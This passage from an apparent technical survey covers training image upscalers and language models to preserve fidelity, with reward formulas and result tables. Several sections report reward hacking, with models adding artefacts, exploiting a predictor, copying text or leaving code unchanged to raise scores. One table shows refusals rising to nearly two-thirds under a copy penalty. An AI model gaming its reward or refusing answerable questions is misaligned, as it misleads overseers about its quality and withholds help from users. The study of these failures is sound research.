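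*Hallucination Score* therefore used DINO and CLIP features, which had agreed best with GPT-4o's marks. The reward is how similar the output's features are to the reference's. A program can calculate how each pixel affects this similarity, then work backwards through the denoising steps to find how each of the diffusion model's parameters affected the pixels. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, for 200 steps, so that the model would keep what it had already learned about realistic pictures. They also added a small reward for MUSIQ, because rewarding feature similarity alone lowered the MUSIQ score.

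The table shows the results for two diffusion models on 3,000 test pictures.

| Model | GPT-4o's mark (5 means no hallucination) | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeSR | 2.99 | 23.68 | 0.319 | 68.67 |
| SeeSR with DINO reward | 3.85 | 23.02 | 0.255 | 70.33 |
| PASD | 2.54 | 23.55 | 0.369 | 65.54 |
| PASD with DINO reward | 3.74 | 22.52 | 0.264 | 70.21 |

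Hallucination fell considerably and the pictures looked slightly better, but PSNR dropped by up to about one decibel. CLIP features also helped, but less. The main evidence is scores from GPT-4o, so people might see a smaller improvement.

The choice of reward strongly affects the results. When the reward used only features from DINO's last layer, SeeSR's hallucination mark rose to 4.25, but its MUSIQ score collapsed to 31.72. When the researchers replaced DINO with squared error and kept a small MUSIQ reward, PSNR rose to 25.63 and MUSIQ to 75.0, both well above the untrained model's scores. But the hallucination mark fell to 1.61, a decline that a developer looking only at PSNR and MUSIQ would have missed.

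Ryou and colleagues trained another upscaler with MUSIQ and VHA+, their fast predictor of hallucination. On one collection of real photographs, VHA+ improved by 31%, while VHA, the slower score it imitates, improved by only 7%. PSNR, LPIPS and MUSIQ improved too, so the training probably helped. But the smaller gain in VHA suggests that the model partly learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

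### Preference and reinforcement training

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *DP²O-SR*, applied preference optimisation to two upscaling models, using software instead of people to rank the outputs. Each model made up to 64 versions of each of 30,000 training pictures, and the researchers paired some of the highest-ranked versions with some of the lowest. Half of the ranking score came from measures that compare a version with the reference picture, and half from measures of appearance alone. Using only the reference-based measures made the pictures too smooth, and using only the appearance measures encouraged hallucinations.

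Even the mixed reward favoured appearance over fidelity in the smaller model. On real photographs, its MUSIQ score rose from 70.44 to 73.16, but its PSNR fell from 23.61 to 22.49. Two of the three reference-based measures in the reward also got worse. The larger model made a similar gain in MUSIQ, and its PSNR fell by only 0.09 decibels.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OARS*, used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the quality of the input:

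reward = *F* × *Q* + *F*^(*Q*/7) × *G*

*F* is fidelity from 0 to 1, *Q* is the input's quality from 1 to 5, and *G* is the gain in quality. Suppose one output is cautious (*F* = 0.95, *G* = 0.2) and another is bold (*F* = 0.80, *G* = 0.8).

| Input | Reward for the cautious output | Reward for the bold output |
|---|---|---|
| Good (*Q* = 4) | 3.99 | 3.90 |
| Poor (*Q* = 1.5) | 1.62 | 1.96 |

The formula discourages needless changes to a good photograph and allows more invention in a bad one. This suits someone restoring holiday pictures, but it is wrong for a blurred licence plate, where a poor input is a reason for more caution.

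When Zhao and colleagues removed the fidelity terms and rewarded only the gain in quality, MUSIQ rose from 68.57 to 71.83 and PSNR fell from 22.71 to 21.38. The model had learned to raise its quality scores by adding unrealistic artefacts, a problem known as reward hacking. The full reward achieved nearly the same MUSIQ score, 71.41, with a higher PSNR of 22.36. However, *F* is based on DISTS, which barely correlated with hallucination in either of the studies compared earlier, so a high *F* gives little assurance that a face or a shop sign is right.

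Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FinPercep-RM*, found similar behaviour with other quality scores. Their upscalers earned high rewards for pictures with local defects and a "painterly" look. The researchers pasted flawed areas from upscaled pictures into clean photographs and trained a reward model to locate them, which reduced the reward hacking. But the reward model receives only the output, so, like MUSIQ, it can't detect when a well-drawn face belongs to someone else.

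Some rewards target fidelity more directly. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists a face restorer trained with a reward for preserving identity, and *RIRF* (2026) rewards both pixel accuracy and the removal of damage that a separate model has diagnosed. An identity reward could teach a model to use whatever evidence the input contains of what the person looks like.

Reward hacking also occurs outside upscaling. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that text-to-image models exploited a wide range of rewards. It also cites a hypothesis that the risk is greater when training works backwards through the reward, as in the DINO experiment, because the model gets precise information about how to raise its score.

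### Showing the user what is uncertain

Running a model from several random starting points can show which details in its pictures did not come from the input. Wu and colleagues give the example of an insect whose wing veins change from one version to the next.

Even when a model generates several versions of an image, none of them may be correct. If it produces the correct version 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that ten samples won't include it. Preference training could make this worse. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it more than halved the variation in MUSIQ quality scores between samples, which is useful in a product that shows a single picture. But if the content also varies less, the samples will make a guess look more certain than it is.

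Software can instead mark the uncertain areas, and Cohen and colleagues cite a method that does this using conformal prediction. Intervals for individual pixels can hide how the pixels depend on each other. In the two-pixel example, both intervals would run from 50 to 150, and the user couldn't tell that one pixel must be dark if the other is bright. Cohen and colleagues also cite a newer method that accounts for this dependence.

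The most cautious choice is to leave doubtful areas blurred. A program could generate many samples and average them only where they disagree. It would need to compare what the samples depict as well as their pixels, or harmless differences between blades of grass would blur a whole lawn. Averaging works poorly for text. If half the samples show a 5 and half show a 6, the average looks like a 6 with one faint stroke, so the program should list both readings.

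## Training language models to summarise and edit faithfully

Language models probably change text they should preserve partly because ordinary training rarely penalises unrequested changes. Developers can add a penalty, but a poorly designed one teaches the model to copy, omit things or leave the edit unfinished.

### Why ordinary training encourages embellishment

Rewarding models only for passing tests can teach them to change more code than a repair needs. *QiMeng-PRepair* trained small open models to repair functions in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing chips, and rewarded each repair that passed the tests, whatever its size. The models' pass rates rose during training, but so did the size of their edits, which eventually exceeded 60% of the length of the faulty program. One model's pass rate on Verilog rose from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share of its repairs that passed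 and changed no more lines than the known repair fell from 36.7% to 8.5%.

A one-line repair and a complete rewrite earn the same reward, so training does nothing to discourage rewriting. That alone doesn't explain why the edits grew. The researchers think the models were making large changes to reach a version that worked, instead of learning to locate the fault. The prompts described what each program should do, so a model could write it from scratch. The growth in edit size was measured, but this explanation for it is conjecture. The idea that the same thing happened to commercial models such as GPT-5.4 is also conjecture, because their developers publish little about the rewards they use.

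There is less direct evidence about human raters and judge models. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) describe length as the best-studied feature that models exploit to raise their rewards. Longer outputs leave more room for embellishment. But people don't seem to prefer large edits when they can see the input. In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed three computer scientists 50 faulty programs, each with two working repairs, and asked which repair was more reasonable. The raters mostly chose the one with fewer changed characters, but the instructions had told them to avoid unnecessary modifications. A rater who sees only a finished function may well prefer one with extra checks, but neither study tested this.

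Training a model to imitate reference summaries can teach it to embellish, because many of them contain unsupported facts. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, cite an earlier finding that longer training on flawed datasets made summaries less consistent with their sources. Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem in training for code, where ordinary fine-tuning on pairs of faulty and repaired programs doesn't distinguish the tokens a model should copy from those it should change.

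Even rewarding a model for useful summaries can encourage it to invent details. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to keep a running summary for a second AI system that can't read the whole history. The natural reward is how well the summary predicts what that system will need, such as the answer to a later question. Jeong and colleagues argue that a model can raise this reward by writing plausible text that suits the likely answer, whether or not the history supports it. For example, if a customer once asked about a thriller, the summary might say that they love thrillers, which would often help the system recommend a film.

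To discourage this, the researchers added a term that measures how much more predictable the original text becomes once the summary is known:

log (probability of the text given the summary / probability of the text without it)

If the summary raises the probability of a passage from 1% to 4%, the term is log 4, or about 1.4. An invented preference doesn't make the conversation more predictable, so it doesn't increase the term. MaxIM did better on factual grounding than ordinary reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and prompting. But the term compares each summary only with the previous summary and the latest exchange, so an invented detail in one summary could later count as part of the history.

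A reward for prediction can also cause omissions. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that wrote user profiles and was rewarded when a profile made the correct prediction about the user more likely. The profiles focused on users' past activity and included little from other sources.

### Training summarisers to keep to the source

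Checkers that compare summaries with their sources can also help train summarisation models. In 2023 Roit and colleagues trained a summarisation model using an entailment model's outputs as the reward. Pham and colleagues note that such a reward can make summaries more consistent with the source but less informative.

Huang and colleagues trained models on summaries with the errors marked, because a single score for a whole summary doesn't show which words lowered it. Four open models with one to eight billion parameters wrote about 112,000 summaries of news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked every stretch of text that was inconsistent with the source. It found inconsistencies in 43% of the summaries, but usually only in a small part of the text. In the largest model's flawed summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, 8% of the tokens were wrong. Training a model to make a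 whole flawed summary less likely would therefore mostly penalise correct text.

The researchers compared three ways to use these labels. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training objective for the marked tokens, so a token with probability *p* has a loss of log *p*. Unlikelihood training uses −log(1 − *p*) instead. Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on flawed ones. It then adds the first copy's parameter changes to the original model and subtracts the second's.

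| Probability of a wrong token | Gradient ascent loss | Unlikelihood loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 |

With gradient ascent, the loss keeps falling, so training continues to suppress a token even when the model is already very unlikely to write it. The unlikelihood loss, by contrast, levels off near zero. This may be why unlikelihood training was the least sensitive to how heavily the researchers weighted the errors. All three methods improved faithfulness, and unlikelihood training improved it most.

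In one conversation, Robert offers to collect balloons and asks Pam to text him the shop's address. A model trained only on faithful summaries wrote that Robert would provide the address. After unlikelihood training, the model wrote that he had asked for it.

GPT-4o marked the errors and also produced one of the three evaluation scores. The models may therefore have learned partly to avoid whatever GPT-4o marks as an error, although the other two scores came from different models.

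### How a model can game a support score

Pham and colleagues studied models rewarded only for the share of their sentences that the source supports. The models wrote long answers to questions using retrieved passages, a task much like summarising several documents. A small fact-checking model calculated the reward.

As with summaries, copying raises this score. In answers that people had checked, 12.2% of the sentences a model had written itself were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the sentences it had copied. If *W* is the share of self-written sentences that have support, *C* is the same share for copied sentences, and *ρ* is the proportion of sentences that the model copies, then:

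reward = *W* + *ρ*(*C* − *W*)

With the human figures, *W* (for newly written sentences) is 0.878 and *C* (for copied sentences) is 0.981. A model that copies 20% of its sentences would score 0.90 and one that copies 80% would score 0.96, even if the sentences they write themselves are equally reliable.

The researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on a set of factual questions. A sentence is empty if the checker accepts it based on the question alone. For example, if the question is about a song's release, a sentence saying that the song came out is empty.

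| Training | Support score | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected short answers present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
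| Preference optimisation | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Plain GRPO produced an almost perfect score, but the answers were mostly copied, very short and less informative. The KL penalty, which keeps a model's word choices close to what they were before this training, stopped the extra copying, but refusals more than doubled. With a penalty on copying, the model declined nearly two-thirds of the questions.

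GRPO makes the problem worse because it treats all the sentences in an answer alike. A copied or empty sentence becomes more likely if the rest of the answer scores well. The researchers calculated that, in a sample of answers, GRPO would have made 72.0% of the copied sentences more likely, almost the same as the 75.5% of supported sentences that the model wrote itself.

Authored-sentence credit rewards only sentences that the model wrote itself, that say more than the question and that the passages support. It also compares each sentence with every other sentence in the group, so a bad sentence no longer gets credit for being in a good answer. In one example, GRPO made a copied sentence, an empty one and a supported one all more likely because they were in the same answer, whereas authored-sentence credit made only the supported one more likely.

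The researchers tested this with four models on five question sets. At the median, the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two judge models rated the answers about as highly as the untrained model's, and rated none of the other trained versions above it.

Giving no credit for copied text suits an assistant that should explain things in its own words. It suits a contract summary less well, because the exact wording of a condition may matter, and it would be wrong for an edit, where most of the output should be a copy. The credit also doesn't depend on what an answer leaves out, so a summarisation model would need a separate reward for coverage.

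Rewards for content also have weaknesses. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a reward for matching the topics of the source documents, which a model could exploit by repeating topic words. The researchers added a length penalty, and two of them checked 200 summaries and found no such repetition. However, they checked only for this known exploit, and a model may exploit the reward in other ways.

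### Choosing among outputs without retraining

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and choose among its outputs. Wang and colleagues' system does this by assembling a summary from the best sentences of several drafts. They compared three rules for choosing the sentences.

Maximal marginal relevance adds one sentence at a time, weighing its quality against its similarity to those already chosen. Integer programming searches for the best combination as a whole. The third rule uses a determinant, a number calculated from a grid of quality and similarity scores. For two sentences with qualities *a* and *b* and similarity *s*, it is roughly:

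*a*²*b*²(1 − *s*²)

Two sentences with a quality of 0.9 each that say nearly the same thing (similarity 0.9) score 0.12 as a pair. Replacing the second with a weaker sentence (0.7) that covers something different (similarity 0.2) raises the score to 0.38, so the rule selects the more varied pair.

No rule was best on every measure. Maximal marginal relevance generally stayed closer to the wording of the reference summaries, while the other two tended to score higher on factual support.

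Selection works only if errors vary from one draft to the next. If every draft omits the same condition, choosing among them cannot restore it. The model also has to write several drafts for each request, whereas a developer has to train it only once.

Selection can also make code edits smaller. With one untrained model, Yang and colleagues took the smallest working repair from ten attempts at each bug, which reduced the average edit from 142.9 characters to 95.5. A trained version averaged 80.7 characters without selection, but the comparison is approximate because the two versions repaired different sets of bugs.

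### A reward for small repairs

Zhu and colleagues made edit size part of the reward. A repair that fails the tests scores −0.2, and one that passes scores:

reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance

| Repair | Excess | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Works, and is the same size as the known repair | 0 | 0.10 |
| Works, with some unnecessary changes | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| Works, with many unnecessary changes | 0.30 | −0.20 |
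| Works, but rewrites much of the function | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Fails the tests | Any | −0.20 |

A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scores lower than a failed one. The formula can also give a less reliable method a higher average reward. If small edits work 60% of the time with no excess, and larger edits work 90% of the time with an excess of 0.18, the average reward is −0.02 for the small edits and −0.09 for the larger ones. Training would then favour the small edits, even though they fail four times as often.

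A programmer with a real bug would usually prefer a large fix to no fix. The reward makes more sense for planted bugs, which have a known small fix.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 4,141 faulty programs, then tested it on the same kinds of fault and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping the minimum and maximum functions. The table compares reinforcement learning with three other methods. The researchers measured general coding skill with LiveCodeBench, a separate test on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

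| Training | Pass rate, familiar faults | Pass rate, new faults | Excess, new faults | General coding skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the known repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Supervised, on the model's own smallest working repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference optimisation, smallest working repair over largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

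After supervised fine-tuning on the known repairs, the model failed on more than half of the new faults, so it seems to have learned to reverse particular faults. Its tiny excess was measured only on the repairs that worked. Reinforcement learning matched the pass rate of preference optimisation on new faults with little more than half the excess, and it didn't reduce the model's general coding skill.

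Another comparison used exactly one fault per program and included the untrained model. Reinforcement learning reduced the excess from 0.089 to 0.024 while the pass rate stayed at about 75%. Preference optimisation reduced it more, to 0.013, but the pass rate fell to 64.0%.

In the main experiment, reinforcement learning had 16 attempts at each program, while the methods that used the model's own repairs had eight. The extra attempts don't explain its advantage, because with only eight, reinforcement learning still passed 76.3% of the new faults, with an excess of 0.030.

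The researchers also varied the reward:

| Reward | Pass rate, new faults | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| Edit size and added complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 |
| Passing the tests and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 |

Edit size worked surprisingly well by itself. Zhu and colleagues attribute this largely to the planted faults, which nearly always needed only a tiny repair. Real bugs may need larger repairs. Adding the complexity score made the edits larger, probably because the score is too coarse for such small repairs.

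Training only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to an otherwise unchanged model, gives most of the improvement. The largest adapter tested had a pass rate of 79.7% and an excess of 0.051, nearly the same as with full training. The smallest had a pass rate of 73.8% and an excess of 0.166. Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is mostly a preference that a model can learn rather than a new skill. A developer can also switch the adapter off when a user wants a thorough rewrite.

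The preference carried over to real bugs in Java projects, although training had used only planted faults in Python. The excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.105 to 0.074 in a 14-billion-parameter version. The pass rates hardly changed and were only 7.0% and 14.5% after training, so these results are evidence only about the bugs these small models could repair, which were probably the easier ones.

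### Other ways to train for smaller edits

Four other methods differ from this one mainly in what they compare an edit with.

| Method | How it encourages small edits | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| PRepair | Compares working repairs of the same program with each other | Tests |
| PAFT | Gives extra weight to tokens that the model should copy | Pairs of faulty and repaired programs |
| AdaPatcher | Marks the suspect lines, then trains the model to prefer smaller repairs | Pairs of programs and tests |
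| CROCODIL | Multiplies the score from the tests by a score for small size | Tests and a developer's own edit |

PRepair gives a failed repair a reward of 0 and a working one slightly less than 1, with a larger penalty for repairs that change more than the other working repairs in their group. If all three attempts in a group work and change 10%, 20% and 30% of the lines, their rewards are about 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96 with the best settings in the Python experiments. A working repair always scores far above a failure, which is not always true under Zhu and colleagues' formula. The penalty applies only when at least 80% of the group's attempts work, so a model first has to learn to repair a program and then to do it with fewer changes.

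Replacing the test-only reward with this one raised the share of precise Verilog repairs from 8.5% to 68.1%, with almost no change in the pass rate. The training programs and the Verilog test came from the same collection, which may have helped. But models trained on one language also made more precise repairs in the other.

PAFT is a form of supervised fine-tuning. A program compares each faulty function with its repaired version, and errors on the tokens they share count double in training. One bug could be fixed by changing the word "break" to "continue", so that a loop would skip one item instead of stopping. Before fine-tuning, the model rewrote the surrounding code, and its version failed. After ordinary fine-tuning, it fixed the bug but added an unnecessary check, while after PAFT it changed only that word.

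DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's pass rate on real Java bugs was 6.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.1% after PAFT, and its average edit fell from 93.5 characters to 80.7. PAFT also changes the order of the training examples and trains on the prompts, so the extra weight doesn't explain the whole gain. Still, these results show that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always fail on unfamiliar bugs. Yang and colleagues used 1,535 faulty programs from a tutoring collection, which were probably more varied than faults planted from a fixed list.

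*Less is More* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaPatcher, which uses one model to mark the lines that seem faulty and another to repair them. The second model learns from pairs in which the preferred version is correct and has fewer changes. This preference training made little difference, raising the share of preserved lines from 56.8% to 57.2% and lowering accuracy from 32.1% to 32.0%. Marking the suspect lines mattered more, since accuracy fell to 28.1% without the training that used those marks. Zhu and colleagues tried the same kind of preference training on their own task, where it had a lower pass rate (71.8%) and a higher excess (0.064) than reinforcement learning.

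Zhong and colleagues designed CROCODIL for models that edit code written by other models. They trained Olmo 3 7B on 355 tasks, all with code written by Qwen3.5. On other functions by Qwen3.5, Olmo's average edit score fell from 0.54 to 0.20, where lower scores mean smaller edits, and the share of edits that passed every test rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. On functions Olmo had written itself, the pass rate fell from 24.1% to 20.3%.

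### When a size penalty teaches under-editing

The smallest possible edit is to change nothing. After CROCODIL's training, Olmo returned the code unchanged in 19.9% of cases, and the reward formula helps to explain why. The score for size is:

size score = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × *m*/*h*)

Here *m* is the size of the model's edit and *h* is the size of the developer's, each calculated as (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1). The test score gives 0.2 for code that builds, up to 0.4 for passing the tests the old code passed, and up to 0.4 for passing the new ones.

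| Output | Test score | Size score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edit, same size as the developer's | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correct edit, four times the size | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Unchanged code that builds and passes all the old tests | 0.6 | Almost 1 | 0.60 |

By this formula, a correct edit more than about twice the size of the developer's can score lower than no edit. Unchanged code doesn't always earn 0.60, since most of the functions that Olmo left unchanged in the evaluation didn't build. But leaving the code alone can be safer when a model is unlikely to edit it correctly.

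Zhong and colleagues found that the trained model was especially likely to miss changes that a renaming made necessary. One task required replacing the type "LexError" with "Reject" throughout a function. The untrained model did this, but the trained one kept the old type and made a different, unnecessary change. The same error in a document would leave an old total in place after someone changed the figures.

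Stronger pressure towards copying also lowered the pass rates of the other methods. When Yang and colleagues counted errors on matching tokens four times instead of twice, PAFT's pass rate fell from 10.1% to 8.2%, because the extra weight makes the model learn less from the tokens that need to change. In a 50-token repair with one changed token, that token makes up 2% of the training signal if all tokens count equally, 1% if the other 49 count twice, and 0.5% if they count four times. PRepair's pass rate on Python fell from 91.2% to 88.8% with a size penalty five times as strong.

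Incomplete tests add to the risk. Zhu and colleagues' reward has no lower limit on the excess, so a repair that passes the tests with fewer changes than the known repair earns a bonus. Sometimes the smaller repair is a neater solution, but if a program has two faults and the tests detect only one, the bonus goes to a repair that leaves the other in place. Developers therefore need tests for a request's necessary consequences, as well as its main change, before penalising the size of an edit.

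### Extending the rewards to prose and office files

These edit-size rewards were built for code, where tests can show whether an edit works and a known repair can indicate how large it should be. A letter or a set of slides usually has no such tests or known repair. Training for document editing can penalise changes in meaning, as RLDE's did, but that doesn't necessarily protect an author's wording, since a model can rephrase every sentence without changing its meaning.

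PRepair's approach is probably the easiest to adapt, because it doesn't require knowing the smallest sufficient edit. The model could produce several versions of a document, and a checker would first reject those that didn't fulfil the request. Training would then favour the smaller edits among the rest. For office files, a program could check each version against a contract that lists the required changes and the protected content. But someone would have to write thousands of these contracts, and a model could learn to make unwanted changes that the contracts don't cover.

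With prose, a judge model would have to assess whether an edit fulfils the request. If it missed an error that the requested change caused elsewhere, such as the wrong total in the library notice, training would reward the version that left the total uncorrected.

Training could use edits that a second instruction can undo, as the DELEGATE-52 benchmark does. The reward could then compare the final result with the original, without needing a known answer for the edit itself. But a model that ignored both instructions would return a perfect copy of the original, so the reward would also have to check that the model made the first edit.

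The right size for an edit depends on the request, so training would also need to include both narrow and broad requests and penalise large edits only for the narrow ones.
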